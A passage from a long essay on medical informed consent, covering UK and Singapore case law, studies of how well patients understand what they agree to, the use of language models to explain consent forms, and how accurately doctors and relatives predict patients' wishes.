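In paragraphs 82 to 85, Kerr and Reed separate two parts of a doctor's work. The first is to investigate the patient's condition and consider which treatments might help and what risks they carry. This takes medical skill, and other doctors are the right people to judge whether it was done well. The second is to discuss the recommended treatment, its risks and the alternatives with the patient. The patient is entitled to decide which risks to run, and may do so for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. Knowing more about a risk does not by itself entitle the doctor to decide whether the patient hears about it.

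They added that medical training does not determine how willing a doctor is to discuss risks. Two obstetricians may agree on every fact about shoulder dystocia and still disagree about whether to mention it, because one has more respect for her patients' right to choose. Under the Bolam test, a court would treat that difference in attitude as a difference between schools of medical thought. The experts at Montgomery's trial resembled this example fairly closely, since the size of the risk was not in dispute and they disagreed about whether she should have been told.

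The Court of Appeal applied the distinction in *Duce* (2018). A woman suffered permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy in 2008 and complained that nobody had warned her of the risk. The court first asked which risks her doctors knew or should have known about, a question it left to medical expertise. She lost because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand the risk of chronic pain well enough for the law to require a warning. The court decides for itself whether a risk was material only if the doctor knew or should have known about it.

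In a short separate judgment, Lady Hale criticised McLellan's statement that caesareans were not in the maternal interests. She thought it looked like a belief that vaginal birth is morally preferable, held strongly enough to justify keeping information from the mother, rather than "a purely medical judgment". Hale wrote that a woman may value natural birth and accept its dangers, or give it up to avoid them, and that doctors must respect either choice.

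Hale may have been unfair to McLellan, who could have been thinking of the ordinary dangers of surgery, and Hale acknowledged that she did not have a full transcript of the evidence. But her main point holds even if McLellan's concerns were purely about health. A caesarean removes nearly all the risk to the baby but exposes the mother to an operation, and medical training does not determine how to weigh one against the other, as with Canterbury's back pain. Hale was less careful about this when she asked what benefits of vaginal delivery could possibly outweigh its risks in such a case, since on her own principles each mother should decide that for herself.

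### Patients who can inform themselves

*Canterbury* rested the duty to disclose on how little patients know. In paragraph 76 of *Montgomery*, Kerr and Reed instead wrote that people can now find out about symptoms, treatments and side effects from the internet, patient groups and leaflets. They added that the law requires information sheets with medicines, which would be pointless if citizens could not understand them. They therefore thought it a mistake to regard patients as uninformed, unable to understand medical matters or wholly dependent on their doctors, and held that the law could no longer assume this. In paragraph 81 they concluded that the law should treat patients, as far as possible, as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain and take responsibility for the risks they accept.

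This seems to weaken the argument for a duty to disclose. If patients could find out about the risks themselves, they would have less need of a doctor who volunteers them. And the same judges criticised the rule about questions on the ground that patients may not know there is anything to ask.

The two passages are compatible if they concern different abilities. A patient may not know a fact but still be able to understand it once someone explains it. Robinson had assumed this in *Canterbury*, but the British judges put more weight on patients' competence to use the information.

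The facts of the case offer little support for the idea that patients can inform themselves. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, had worked for a pharmaceutical company, and had a mother and sister who were both general practitioners. She was worried about the right thing but still went into labour without knowing of a danger that affected about one diabetic mother in ten. Information was harder to find in 1999 than in 2015, but few patients in either year would have had her advantages. Paragraph 76 also cites no research on how well patients understand what they read.

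Kerr and Reed based the ruling on self-determination as well as on this picture of the modern patient. They regarded self-determination as a value underlying both the common law and human rights law, and said that respect for patients' dignity "requires no less". If medicine became too complicated for most people to follow even when doctors explained it well, the argument from patients' competence would lose much of its force. Patients might still be entitled to decide what happens to their own bodies, but the duty to inform would do less to help them exercise that right.

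### An inexpert decision?

In *Montgomery on informed consent: an inexpert decision?* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery and Elsa Montgomery, from a faculty of nursing and midwifery, argue that the court could uphold autonomy in this case only by ignoring the patient's actual choices and characteristics and replacing them with a stereotype. They also accuse the judges of misrepresenting professional guidance and failing to understand professional expertise, and they expect the new test to be unpredictable.

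The charge of stereotyping has some basis. Nadine Montgomery was an educated woman who accepted her doctor's advice and never asked for a caesarean, and the court relied partly on evidence about what diabetic women in general would do. But she accepted the advice without knowing of the risk, so we can infer little from it about what she would have chosen had she known. McLellan also testified about Montgomery specifically. Hindsight might have influenced Montgomery's own account, as the trial judge suspected, but McLellan had no motive to exaggerate how certainly her patient would have refused a vaginal birth.

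The critics also cannot easily claim that outsiders imposed the ruling on the profession. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, took part in the case. In its 2008 guidance, it had already told doctors to explain the options and to warn of serious harm even if the risk was very small, and the editions in force in 1999 were broadly similar. The critics could reply that professional guidance leaves room for judgment that a legal duty does not. Kerr and Reed thought the legal duty was necessary to make doctors who are hurried, or who dislike such conversations, stop and talk.

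The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Before discussing treatments, a doctor has to decide which ones are worth discussing, and that decision draws on medical knowledge and on views about what is good for the patient. In paragraph 87, the court required doctors to mention "reasonable" alternatives but did not say who decides what is reasonable.

### Who draws up the list of options

The 2015 ruling does not entitle patients to demand a treatment. Lady Hale wrote that a woman could not force a doctor to provide something the doctor considered futile or inappropriate, and Kerr and Reed noted that decisions about budgets and hospital administration also limit what doctors can offer. Patients have a right to choose among the available treatments, so their choice depends heavily on who decides what is available.

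The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned Neil McCulloch, who went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not prescribe or mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, which doctors use to treat pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He was not in pain when she saw him, and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis. The day after his second discharge, his heart stopped and he died, and pericarditis was part of the recorded cause. His family argued that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs and let him choose.

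Their lawyers wanted judges to decide which alternatives were reasonable, mainly by considering what a reasonable patient would want to hear about. They cited *Canterbury* and *Rogers v. Whitaker* and argued that a doctor's opinion about whether a treatment is suitable includes a value judgment that the patient may not share. They also argued that a doctor who did not want to provide an alternative could say so, and the patient could look for another doctor.

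The court rejected this and applied the Bolam test to the list of alternatives. In the court's example, a diagnosis has ten possible treatments, each of which a responsible body of doctors would regard as an option. The patient's doctor, supported by a responsible body of colleagues, thinks only four of them reasonable. The doctor must describe all four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and must also discuss having no treatment if that is reasonable. The doctor need not mention the other six, even if they know that other responsible doctors regard one of the six as reasonable.

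The UK Supreme Court gave several reasons for letting doctors narrow the options. The General Medical Council and the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, had both told the judges that this takes clinical judgment. A different rule would make doctors describe treatments they thought unsuitable, and might leave patients with too many fringe remedies to consider. Doctors also could not predict which treatments a court would later call reasonable. The court's rule does not allow doctors to mention only the treatment they prefer, and a court can still disregard expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis.

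These reasons are persuasive when a doctor has ruled out a treatment on medical grounds, as in one judge's example of a common drug that would interact dangerously with a patient's other medicines. They are less persuasive when a doctor has ruled out a treatment because its benefits do not seem worth its burdens. An oncologist might think a harsh course of chemotherapy unreasonable for a few more months of life, and many colleagues might agree. But a patient who would gladly accept the side effects to see a grandchild born may never learn that another hospital would have offered it. Two patients with the same illness can be told about different options because their doctors have different attitudes. In 2015 the court rejected the Bolam test for risks partly because of this kind of variation.

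A missing option is also harder for a patient to notice than a risk. If McLellan had told Montgomery about shoulder dystocia but not caesareans, Montgomery would probably have asked about them, since most people know they exist. A patient who has never heard of a drug wouldn't know to ask about it. The court allowed patients to request more information about the reasonable alternatives, but patients will only ask what is missing if they suspect that the list is incomplete.

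The UK Supreme Court observed that no responsible body of doctors denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative in Montgomery's case, so the new rule would not have changed the result. American courts had reached a similar position on alternatives but explained it less.

### Singapore's partial return to professional opinion

Singapore has gone further and restored part of the professional standard for all medical advice, including the disclosure of risks. In *Hii Chii Kok* (2017), its Court of Appeal had adopted a test similar to the British one. Soon afterwards a disciplinary tribunal fined a doctor, Lim Lian Arn, the maximum of 100,000 Singapore dollars for not telling a patient about possible complications of a routine steroid injection. Judges overturned the conviction in 2019 and called it a miscarriage of justice, but the case alarmed doctors.

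Tong (2020), the minister who introduced the reform, cited a survey in *Opening Speech For Second Reading Of The Civil Law (Amendment) Bill* showing that fewer doctors offered that injection after the fine and that its median price rose. He said some doctors were giving patients "voluminous amounts of information" to protect themselves, and that one consultant had admitted spending up to 30 minutes on explanations mainly out of caution. Patients understood less despite being told more.

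The survey is better evidence about the effect of a large fine than about the 2017 test. A disciplinary tribunal imposed the fine, whereas the test governs compensation claims. Tong said that much of the uncertainty about the test was probably only perceived, though doctors who wrongly believe they are at risk may still practise defensively.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Civil Law (Amendment) Bill* (2020) protects healthcare professionals who advise patients in a way that a respectable body of medical opinion accepts, provided that the opinion is logical. This resembles the Bolam test, but an opinion counts only if it requires the professional to give the patient two kinds of information. The first is whatever a person in the patient's circumstances would reasonably need to make an informed decision. The second is anything that the professional knows, or ought to know, is important to this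 patient for personal reasons. In one of the statute's illustrations, a patient's old hospital records show that she dreads having dry skin on her knee. Her surgeon must tell her that a knee replacement could cause it, even though few other patients would care about that risk.

Doctors may support withholding such information only if there is a reasonable justification. The statute's example of a reason that is not enough by itself is a doctor's belief that a procedure is in the patient's best interests and that knowing the risks would put the patient off. McLellan's explanation would therefore have failed in Singapore too. Professional opinion again counts in deciding how the patient's needs apply to particular cases, but it cannot justify disregarding them. Singapore's law is also stricter than the British second limb about evidence of unusual concerns, which must come from what the patient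 said or from medical records that the professional ought to have reviewed.

The reform came into force on 1 July 2022, and its effect is still uncertain. In *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, the law firm Kennedys expects the courts to adjust the standard to the complexity of the procedure. It cites *Cheng v. Khoo* (2025), in which a woman complained that her doctor had not obtained her consent to several steps during childbirth, including an episiotomy (a cut that widens the vaginal opening) and manual pressure on her abdomen. The High Court dismissed her claim. The judge thought it would have been good to tell her first, but held that doctors in Singapore need no formal consent for these routine parts of a vaginal birth.

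The reasoning makes sense for the many small steps in a procedure the patient has agreed to. An episiotomy is a larger step, and some women would strongly object to it. When a court treats a step as routine because doctors do, it lets professional practice define how much the patient has agreed to. This brings back some of the problem that the reasonable-patient standard was supposed to remove.

### Claims and causation after 2015

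Kerr and Reed expected some critics to predict more lawsuits. They replied that patients who know the dangers and choose to accept them may be less inclined to sue when something goes wrong than patients who left that choice to their doctors.

So far the number of claims has gone up. Queen Mary University of London's *Sharp rise in NHS negligence claims for lack of informed consent* describes a study of some 70,000 claims that the National Health Service settled between 2005 and 2019. Just over 2,300 of them, about 3 percent, involved a failure to inform. The number of these settlements was growing by about 10 a year before the ruling in March 2015 and by about 40 a year afterwards. The university reports this as a fourfold rise in cases, though it was the yearly increase that rose fourfold. The annual cost of these claims went from £28 million to £62 million, while the cost per claim stayed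 steady.

Other kinds of claim did not accelerate in the same way, so the ruling probably caused much of the change. David Wald, the cardiologist who led the study, thinks that lawyers now add complaints about consent to cases that might otherwise fail. Claims in which failure to inform was a secondary complaint grew fastest, nearly tenfold, which supports this view. He also thinks that the court's hope of less litigation has proved wrong.

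The figures are less conclusive on the second. Negligence claims often take years to settle, so many of those settled by 2019 probably concerned conversations that took place before the ruling. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether patients sue less often after a proper discussion. An increase was also likely once patients with a valid complaint no longer had to overcome the Bolam test, and we can't tell from the number of settlements how many were deserved.

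Later figures suggest a slower rise. Ainsworth, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Informed consent failures*, report that claims with failure to warn as their primary cause nearly doubled, from 128 in 2011–12 to 248 in 2021–22. That count leaves out the secondary complaints that grew fastest. Clinical claims overall are also still rising. NHS Resolution's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) records 15,236 new claims, up from 14,428 the year before.

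Patients still have to prove causation, and many fail. Browne Jacobson's *Healthcare insurers and indemnifiers post 2025* discusses several 2025 rulings, including *Hakmi*, in which the court found a breach of the duty to obtain informed consent but dismissed the claim because the breach had not caused the injury. The patient in *Duce* would have lost on this ground too, since the trial judge found that she would have had the hysterectomy even if warned.

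The House of Lords had relaxed the requirement once, in *Chester v. Afshar* (2004). A surgeon had not mentioned a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious harm from a spinal operation, and the harm occurred. If warned, the patient would have postponed the operation to consider the alternatives, but she might have had it later at the same risk. A majority awarded her compensation anyway. In 2015 the Supreme Court did not need to decide how far that exception extends, because McLellan's evidence had shown what her patient would have chosen.

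## Whether patients understand what they agree to

The judges in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* assumed that most patients could follow a clear explanation. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how much people understand. They have mostly questioned people who joined clinical trials, where the rules on consent are stricter than in ordinary treatment.

### What people know after they consent

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of trial participants and of parents who had consented for a child. On average, these shares understood each point:

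| Point tested | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Their information would stay confidential | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
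| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| What a placebo (a dummy treatment) is | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

The results also depended on how researchers asked. Two-thirds of participants seemed to understand the risks, but only 54.9 percent could name one. People did worse on several points when answering in their own words than when picking from a list, where some presumably guessed. Understanding did not improve over the thirty years. Tam and colleagues suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, though their data may also have been too limited to detect a small gain.

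In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants' knowledge by questionnaire, leaving out any that only asked whether people felt informed. The results varied widely. Only 10 percent of 105 patients in Argentine rheumatology trials understood that chance decided their treatment, compared with up to 96 percent in an American HIV vaccine study. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7 percent of participants understood the side effects, while in a larger study in Botswana about 90 percent understood the risks. In the Mali trial, 85 percent of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21 percent of rural participants did.

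Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of participants understand risks, placebos and random assignment. But in several of the 14 studies they reviewed, most participants understood these things. Some researchers also waited months or years before questioning participants, so they were partly testing memory.

But forgetting can't explain all the mistakes. For *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 American adults a consent form for a stroke drug trial and questioned them immediately afterwards. The adults answered 71 percent of the questions correctly on average, but 95 percent of them felt well informed or very well informed. The Argentine patients were also overconfident: 51 percent rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14 percent scored high on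 the test.

There is less evidence about ordinary treatment. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* compared trial participants with patients receiving routine care at the same cancer centre. Most people in both groups said they understood well, but 20 percent of each could not correctly name their cancer. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes an American study of patients having gallbladder or hernia surgery. Under the hospital's usual practice, they scored about 50 percent on a test of the risks, benefits and alternatives.

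These studies suggest that people are more likely to know they can refuse than to know exactly what they are agreeing to. But people do not always know they can refuse, either. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a malnutrition survey in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia in which about 26 percent of participants understood that they were taking part in research, and 27 percent knew that they could withdraw.

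### The therapeutic misconception

Suppose a woman with breast cancer joins a trial in which a computer randomly assigns her one of two drugs. She may believe that her doctor picked the drug that suits her best. The trial is meant to find out which drug works better, mainly to benefit future patients. Confusing research with personal medical care is called the therapeutic misconception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it leads people to overestimate the benefits of taking part and to play down the risks.

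Tam and colleagues found that 62.4 percent of participants did not have the misconception, which they defined narrowly as not realising that the treatment might fail. It was more common in phase I trials, which test the safety and dose of a new drug on a small number of people, but participants in those trials were more likely than others to know the risks and their right to leave.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include an American study of 50 cancer patients, all of whom knew that they were taking part in research. Only a fifth understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks. A patient who misunderstands what being in research means for her is making a more serious mistake than getting a percentage wrong, because she is wrong about her adviser's aims. Patients have good reason to trust a doctor who is trying only to make them better. A researcher may care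 about them too, but also needs to complete the study.

### What improves understanding

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that tells patients their options and the chances of good and bad results, and helps them work out what matters to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with patients who received usual care, those who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests. They were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and probably about 75 percent more likely to choose an option that matched their informed values. They did not regret their decisions any less. Using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by about a minute and a half.

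A cheaper method is teach-back, in which the doctor asks patients to repeat the information in their own words and corrects any mistakes. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, cite a systematic review in which teach-back or similar testing improved understanding in all three trials, as did 11 of 13 interactive digital tools. It is less clear how long the gains last. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a small study of surgical patients, found that teach-back helped them understand risks and benefits without making visits much longer.

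Few doctors seem to use the teach-back method. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17 percent of hospital trainees in internal medicine said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them. At least some of the ignorance in the earlier studies is therefore probably due to how doctors explain things rather than to limits on what patients can learn.

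Better forms also improve understanding, but a form can be too short. Emanuel and colleagues randomly assigned their volunteers to one of three forms for the same trial. People who read the original, which had 21 pages and required roughly an eleventh-grade reading level, answered 65.7 percent of the questions correctly. A 14-page version with simpler words, shorter sentences and tables raised the score to 79.3 percent. Readers of a three-page version, which was as easy to read as the 14-page one, scored 69.3 percent, not significantly better than readers of the original, probably because it left out too much. The volunteers were only imagining that they were patients, and real patients may read more carefully or be too anxious to concentrate.

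### Explanations from language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite consent forms and answer patients' questions. The largest test of how well they simplify writing is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), by researchers at Google. The researchers gave 4,563 people either an original text or an AI-simplified version. The texts came from medicine, law, finance and other fields, but did not include consent forms. The share of questions answered correctly was 3.9 percentage points higher among readers of the simplified versions, whether or not they could look back at the text.

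Models can also cut too much. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*, ChatGPT reduced plastic surgery consent forms from an average of 5,257 words to 959, a cut of 81 percent, the same as in Emanuel's three-page form. The shortened forms were still at about a tenth-grade reading level. Koliou and colleagues describe a Korean study in which a model made information about liver surgery easier to read, but reviewers thought it described the risks less well than the original. None of the studies they reviewed of AI-edited surgical forms showed that patients understood more.

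Trials in which AI explained procedures directly to patients are more encouraging, but there are few. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, most of which assessed documents or chatbot answers without testing patients. In one randomized trial, patients who had help from AI understood the risks of a procedure better than those informed by a physician. In another, on vasectomy, clinicians thought patients who had used the AI understood more, and consultations were about three minutes shorter. Patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied.

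Only the first of those results measured understanding. Patients' own reports are weak evidence, because people feel well informed even when they do badly on tests. The same problem affects a survey in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, where more than 80 percent of participants said that AI summaries of cancer trial forms had improved their understanding. The model also made errors when it went beyond the original text. Dababneh and colleagues report that ChatGPT invented 37 percent of its references in one study. Most of this research used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

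A chatbot may also help patients who are embarrassed to ask questions. In a Canadian study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, one in ten participants admitted being afraid to ask. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes that patients first meet a doctor and then discuss the decision with a language model at home for as long as they like. The model would report the patient's questions and apparent misunderstandings to the doctor, who would go through them with the patient before obtaining consent.

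Patients may still want a person to do the explaining. Koliou and colleagues describe a British experiment in which researchers attributed the same consent conversation to an AI, a junior doctor or a surgeon and asked people to judge it. Of those who thought AI was involved, 87.6 percent considered the consent valid but only 59.5 percent were satisfied. Of those who thought a doctor had led the conversation, more than 93 percent were satisfied.

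### Leaving the decision to the doctor

In a national survey that Wendy Levinson and colleagues published in 2005, 52 percent of more than 2,700 American adults preferred to leave final decisions to their physician, but 96 percent wanted the physician to offer them choices and ask their opinion. Some patients may hand over decisions because they don't know enough to make them. In the Cochrane trials, people who used decision aids were 28 percent less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

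The courts in *Henderson* and *Montgomery* allowed patients to decline information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual argument that informed consent is a right, not a duty, so patients should be free to waive it. On this view, a patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best is exercising her right to decide. Many bioethicists are nevertheless wary of such open-ended consent and would rather doctors ask for consent to each treatment.

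When a patient lets her doctor decide for her, it matters a lot whether she can change her mind. If she says "decide for me unless I tell you otherwise", she can take the decision back at any time. But if she promised to accept whatever the doctor did, even over her later protests, she would lose control of her own body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be able to waive the right to information but not the right to withdraw consent to something done to their bodies.

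Revocable delegation can therefore be a real exercise of the right, but the patient still needs to know roughly what kind of decision she is handing over, and whether the person who will make it is trying to help her. A trial participant with the therapeutic misconception may get the second point wrong, because she thinks her doctor will choose the treatment that is best for her, when it will be assigned at random.

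### Whether consent requires understanding

If many patients misunderstand what they agree to, either much of their consent is invalid or valid consent requires less than understanding. In 1986, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued that consent makes a treatment legitimate only if the patient autonomously authorizes it, which requires her to substantially understand it. Disclosure matters because it helps patients understand, which is why a heart surgeon who needs a heart operation does not have to sit through the usual explanation.

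This view implies that doctors wrongly treated many of the people in the studies above. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska accept something close to that, and call current practice in clinical trials ethically questionable. If understanding is all that matters, doctors should also leave out some serious risks when the full list is too long for patients to absorb. Many people would object to that, which suggests that disclosure has another purpose, such as making doctors accountable for what they do.

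On the demanding view, a patient cannot validly consent to a treatment that can't be explained to her, but she may not need to understand everything about it. Canterbury could have weighed a 1 percent risk of paralysis without knowing how a neurosurgeon arrived at that figure. The demanding view rules out consent only when patients cannot grasp what might happen to them, not whenever they cannot follow their doctor's reasoning. Some experiences may be impossible to grasp in advance, even if the facts are simple, because they change what a person cares about.

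Other philosophers think that consent can be valid without understanding if the doctor has behaved properly. They give different accounts of what this involves:

- Gopal Sreenivasan argues that it is enough to give people a fair opportunity to understand.
- For Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, the important thing is that nobody obtains consent by fraud.
- Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer ask whether the doctor or researcher has treated the person fairly.

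These views work well when a patient ignores a simple explanation she could easily have followed, since it seems harsh to blame her doctor for her ignorance. But if the doctor notices that she has misunderstood a serious risk, he should surely try again, even if his first explanation was honest and clear. Millum and Bromwich can accept this by saying that doctors have duties besides avoiding fraud. Still, if the doctor should try again because her understanding matters, it is less clear why her consent could be valid without it.

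The three views differ when the treatment can't be explained to the patient. Sreenivasan's argument is much weaker here, because an opportunity to understand does little for someone who could never have understood. On Millum and Bromwich's view, consent could still be valid if the doctor was honest, including about how much he couldn't explain. Miller and Wertheimer could also accept the consent if the arrangement was fair. But patients who can't follow an explanation would also struggle to detect fraud or unfair treatment, so someone else would have to check.

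Keren and Lev argued in 2022 that consent can remain valid if patients know that they understand poorly and so withhold judgment. A patient who says, "I don't really follow this, but I want to go ahead," is mistaken about much less than one who wrongly thinks she has understood. This view allows a patient to consent to something inexplicable, as long as she recognises that it is inexplicable to her.

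Many patients do not meet even this condition. The Argentine patients who overrated their knowledge did not know how little they understood, and neither did most of the volunteers who felt well informed after reading Emanuel's forms. Teach-back could help, because people often discover that they don't understand something when they try to explain it. Patients who still don't understand after trying would at least be aware of it.

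### Relying on what other people know

Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, think it is a mistake to expect patients to understand entirely on their own. The crew of a large ship can bring it into port although no single member knows everything needed to navigate it. Couples divide up the work of remembering birthdays and bills. Most people think they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists usually call this overconfidence, but Wilkinson and Levy prefer to interpret it as people treating knowledge held by others as partly their own.

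They say the same about values. A patient may care about independence without knowing what independence would mean after a stroke, and may only work that out by talking to people she trusts. Wilkinson and Levy call such support "scaffolding". They think doctors should ask patients whom they turned to for earlier big decisions, and gently encourage them to do so again. Patients may refuse this help or leave the decision to the doctor.

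The theory fits how people make most decisions, but not everything that other people know can count as the patient's own knowledge. The Chicago doctors of 1961 knew which of their patients had cancer, yet those patients did not understand their situation. Allen and colleagues mention a finding that people feel they understand something better when experts understand it, but only if they believe they have access to the experts' knowledge. For scaffolding to support consent, patients must at least be able to draw on what others know, which they cannot do when a doctor keeps the diagnosis secret.

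Patients must also rely on the right people. Wilkinson and Levy say that people stay alert to signs of whether an adviser is competent, means them well and agrees with other experts. But patients can misjudge an adviser's aims, as the therapeutic misconception shows. Relatives may also pressure a patient instead of helping her think. Wilkinson and Levy admit that doctors rarely know a patient well enough to tell which is happening, and call for research on how doctors could tell.

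On this account, a patient could consent to a treatment that nobody can explain to her if someone she trusts understands it. A sister who is a nurse, or a second specialist, might be able to follow her doctor's reasoning and tell her whether it makes sense. If only the doctor could follow it, the patient would have no independent source of understanding. She could still ask how often the doctor had been right before and what the doctor stood to gain, and her friends could help her decide what she wanted from the treatment.

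## Whether anyone else can know what a patient wants

A patient who cannot follow her doctor's reasoning may still know something he does not, which is what she wants from the treatment. The commonest defence of leaving the decision to her starts there:

1. The doctor knows more than the patient about the medical facts.
2. The patient knows more than the doctor about what matters to her.
3. The right choice for her depends on both.
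4. The doctor can pass on the facts more easily than the patient can pass on her values.
5. So the patient, once informed, is better placed to choose well, and the doctor should defer to her.

If the fourth claim were false, the argument could equally support letting the doctor decide. The patient would describe her priorities and the doctor would choose the treatment that suited them, as an architect designs a house from a client's description. In Canterbury's case the claim seems right. Spence could have explained a 1 percent risk of paralysis in a sentence, but Canterbury would have struggled to convey how bad his pain was, how he would cope with losing the use of his legs, and how the two compared. Tests of patients' understanding show that doctors often fail to convey the facts too, so the claim can only be that values are even harder to convey.

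The argument makes deference to the patient depend on who knows what. If someone else knew both the medicine and the patient's values better than she did, the argument would give no reason to let her decide.

### Mill and Veatch

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about their own well-being than others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists apply both points to patients and add that medical training does little to prepare doctors to know what a patient cares about apart from health. Mill also held that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds, which would give them a right to decide even if they judged badly.

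Knowing what a patient wants and caring about it are separate advantages. A surgeon might understand exactly how much a patient dreads an operation and still recommend it because he enjoys performing it or his hospital needs the income.

In a 1973 article, the bioethicist Robert Veatch accused doctors of assuming that because they know what a treatment is likely to do, they also know whether it is worth having. He called this mistake the "generalization of expertise." Lady Hale suspected Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician of something similar.

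Doctors do learn about values from practice. A surgeon who has watched hundreds of people adjust to a colostomy bag may know that most of them mind it less than they expected to. But the surgeon can tell the patient this, like any other fact, and it doesn't establish how this particular patient will feel.

Weinstein (2026), a surgeon who used to run a large American health system, applies the same reasoning to software in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*. He argues that AI does not know a patient's goals, fears, obligations or tolerance for risk. The "ever" in his title is a strong claim, because researchers can test how well software predicts what people want, as they have with doctors and relatives.

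### How well doctors guess

In *Patients' Preferences Matter* (2012), Al Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argue that choosing a treatment takes two diagnoses, one of the disease and one of the patient's preferences. They define a preference diagnosis as the doctor's inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. They give the example of two women who have breast surgery. Linda turns out not to have had cancer. The hospital had mixed up her biopsy results, and it investigates at once. Susan does have cancer, but she is 78 and has heart failure. After her mastectomy, she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead because she expected to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have chosen the same but says nothing, so her doctor never finds out about his mistake and can't learn from it.

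The best-known figures in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (*BMJ*, 2012) suggest that doctors often misjudge what patients want. Doctors believed that 71 percent of breast cancer patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7 percent of patients said so. They also believed that 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59 percent of patients did. Both pairs of figures come from a 2010 paper by Lee and colleagues, and the *BMJ* summary does not give the number of doctors or patients who took part.

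The figures describe what doctors believed about patients as a group, not what they would have guessed about a woman they had talked to. But a mistake of that size would mislead them about individuals too. A doctor who assumed that a random 71 percent of his patients gave priority to keeping the breast, and that the rest did not, would be right about roughly a third of all his patients. A doctor who had read the survey and assumed that none did would be right about 93 percent, though wrong about every woman who did.

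Local habits seem to influence treatment as well. In England in 2010, the rate of procedures to open narrowed heart arteries in patients with stable angina (chest pain on exertion) varied nearly tenfold across 152 health authority areas. Mulley and his co-authors attribute such differences partly to uncertainty about what patients want, which leaves doctors to do whatever the local hospital is equipped for.

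A doctor can't always solve the problem by asking, because patients often change their minds when they learn more. In an American study of the same heart procedure, nearly 90 percent of patients wrongly believed that it would reduce their risk of a heart attack. In a Toronto trial, 75 percent of angina patients preferred surgery under usual care, but only 58 percent did after using a decision aid. When men with an enlarged prostate learned that surgery might harm their sex lives, 40 percent fewer wanted it. These men presumably already knew that they cared about sex but not that the operation put it at risk, so the argument for deference applies only to patients who have been told the facts.

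### How well relatives guess

When a relative decides for a patient who lacks capacity, the law in many places asks the relative to choose as the patient would have chosen. This rule, known as substituted judgment, assumes that people close to the patient know what she would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, tested that assumption using 16 studies. In these studies, patients said whether they would want a treatment in a hypothetical situation, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, tried to predict the answer. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

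Later work gives a similar figure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71 percent between patients and surrogates in dementia studies, though individual studies ranged from 33 to 100 percent. The review also includes two studies in which talking or listening seemed to help. In one, surrogates predicted the patient's wishes better after hearing her discuss her values with a researcher. Perhaps the conversations families have by themselves are too vague to be useful.

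Relatives also overrate their knowledge. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 Swiss people over 50 whose partners had taken the same survey. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well. Depending on the question, 35 to 81 percent were right. The low figures are partly due to strict marking, since most questions required people to pick their partner's exact answer from four degrees of importance. On average, they did so for 46 percent of the questions, but for 78 percent they could at least tell whether their partner considered something important.

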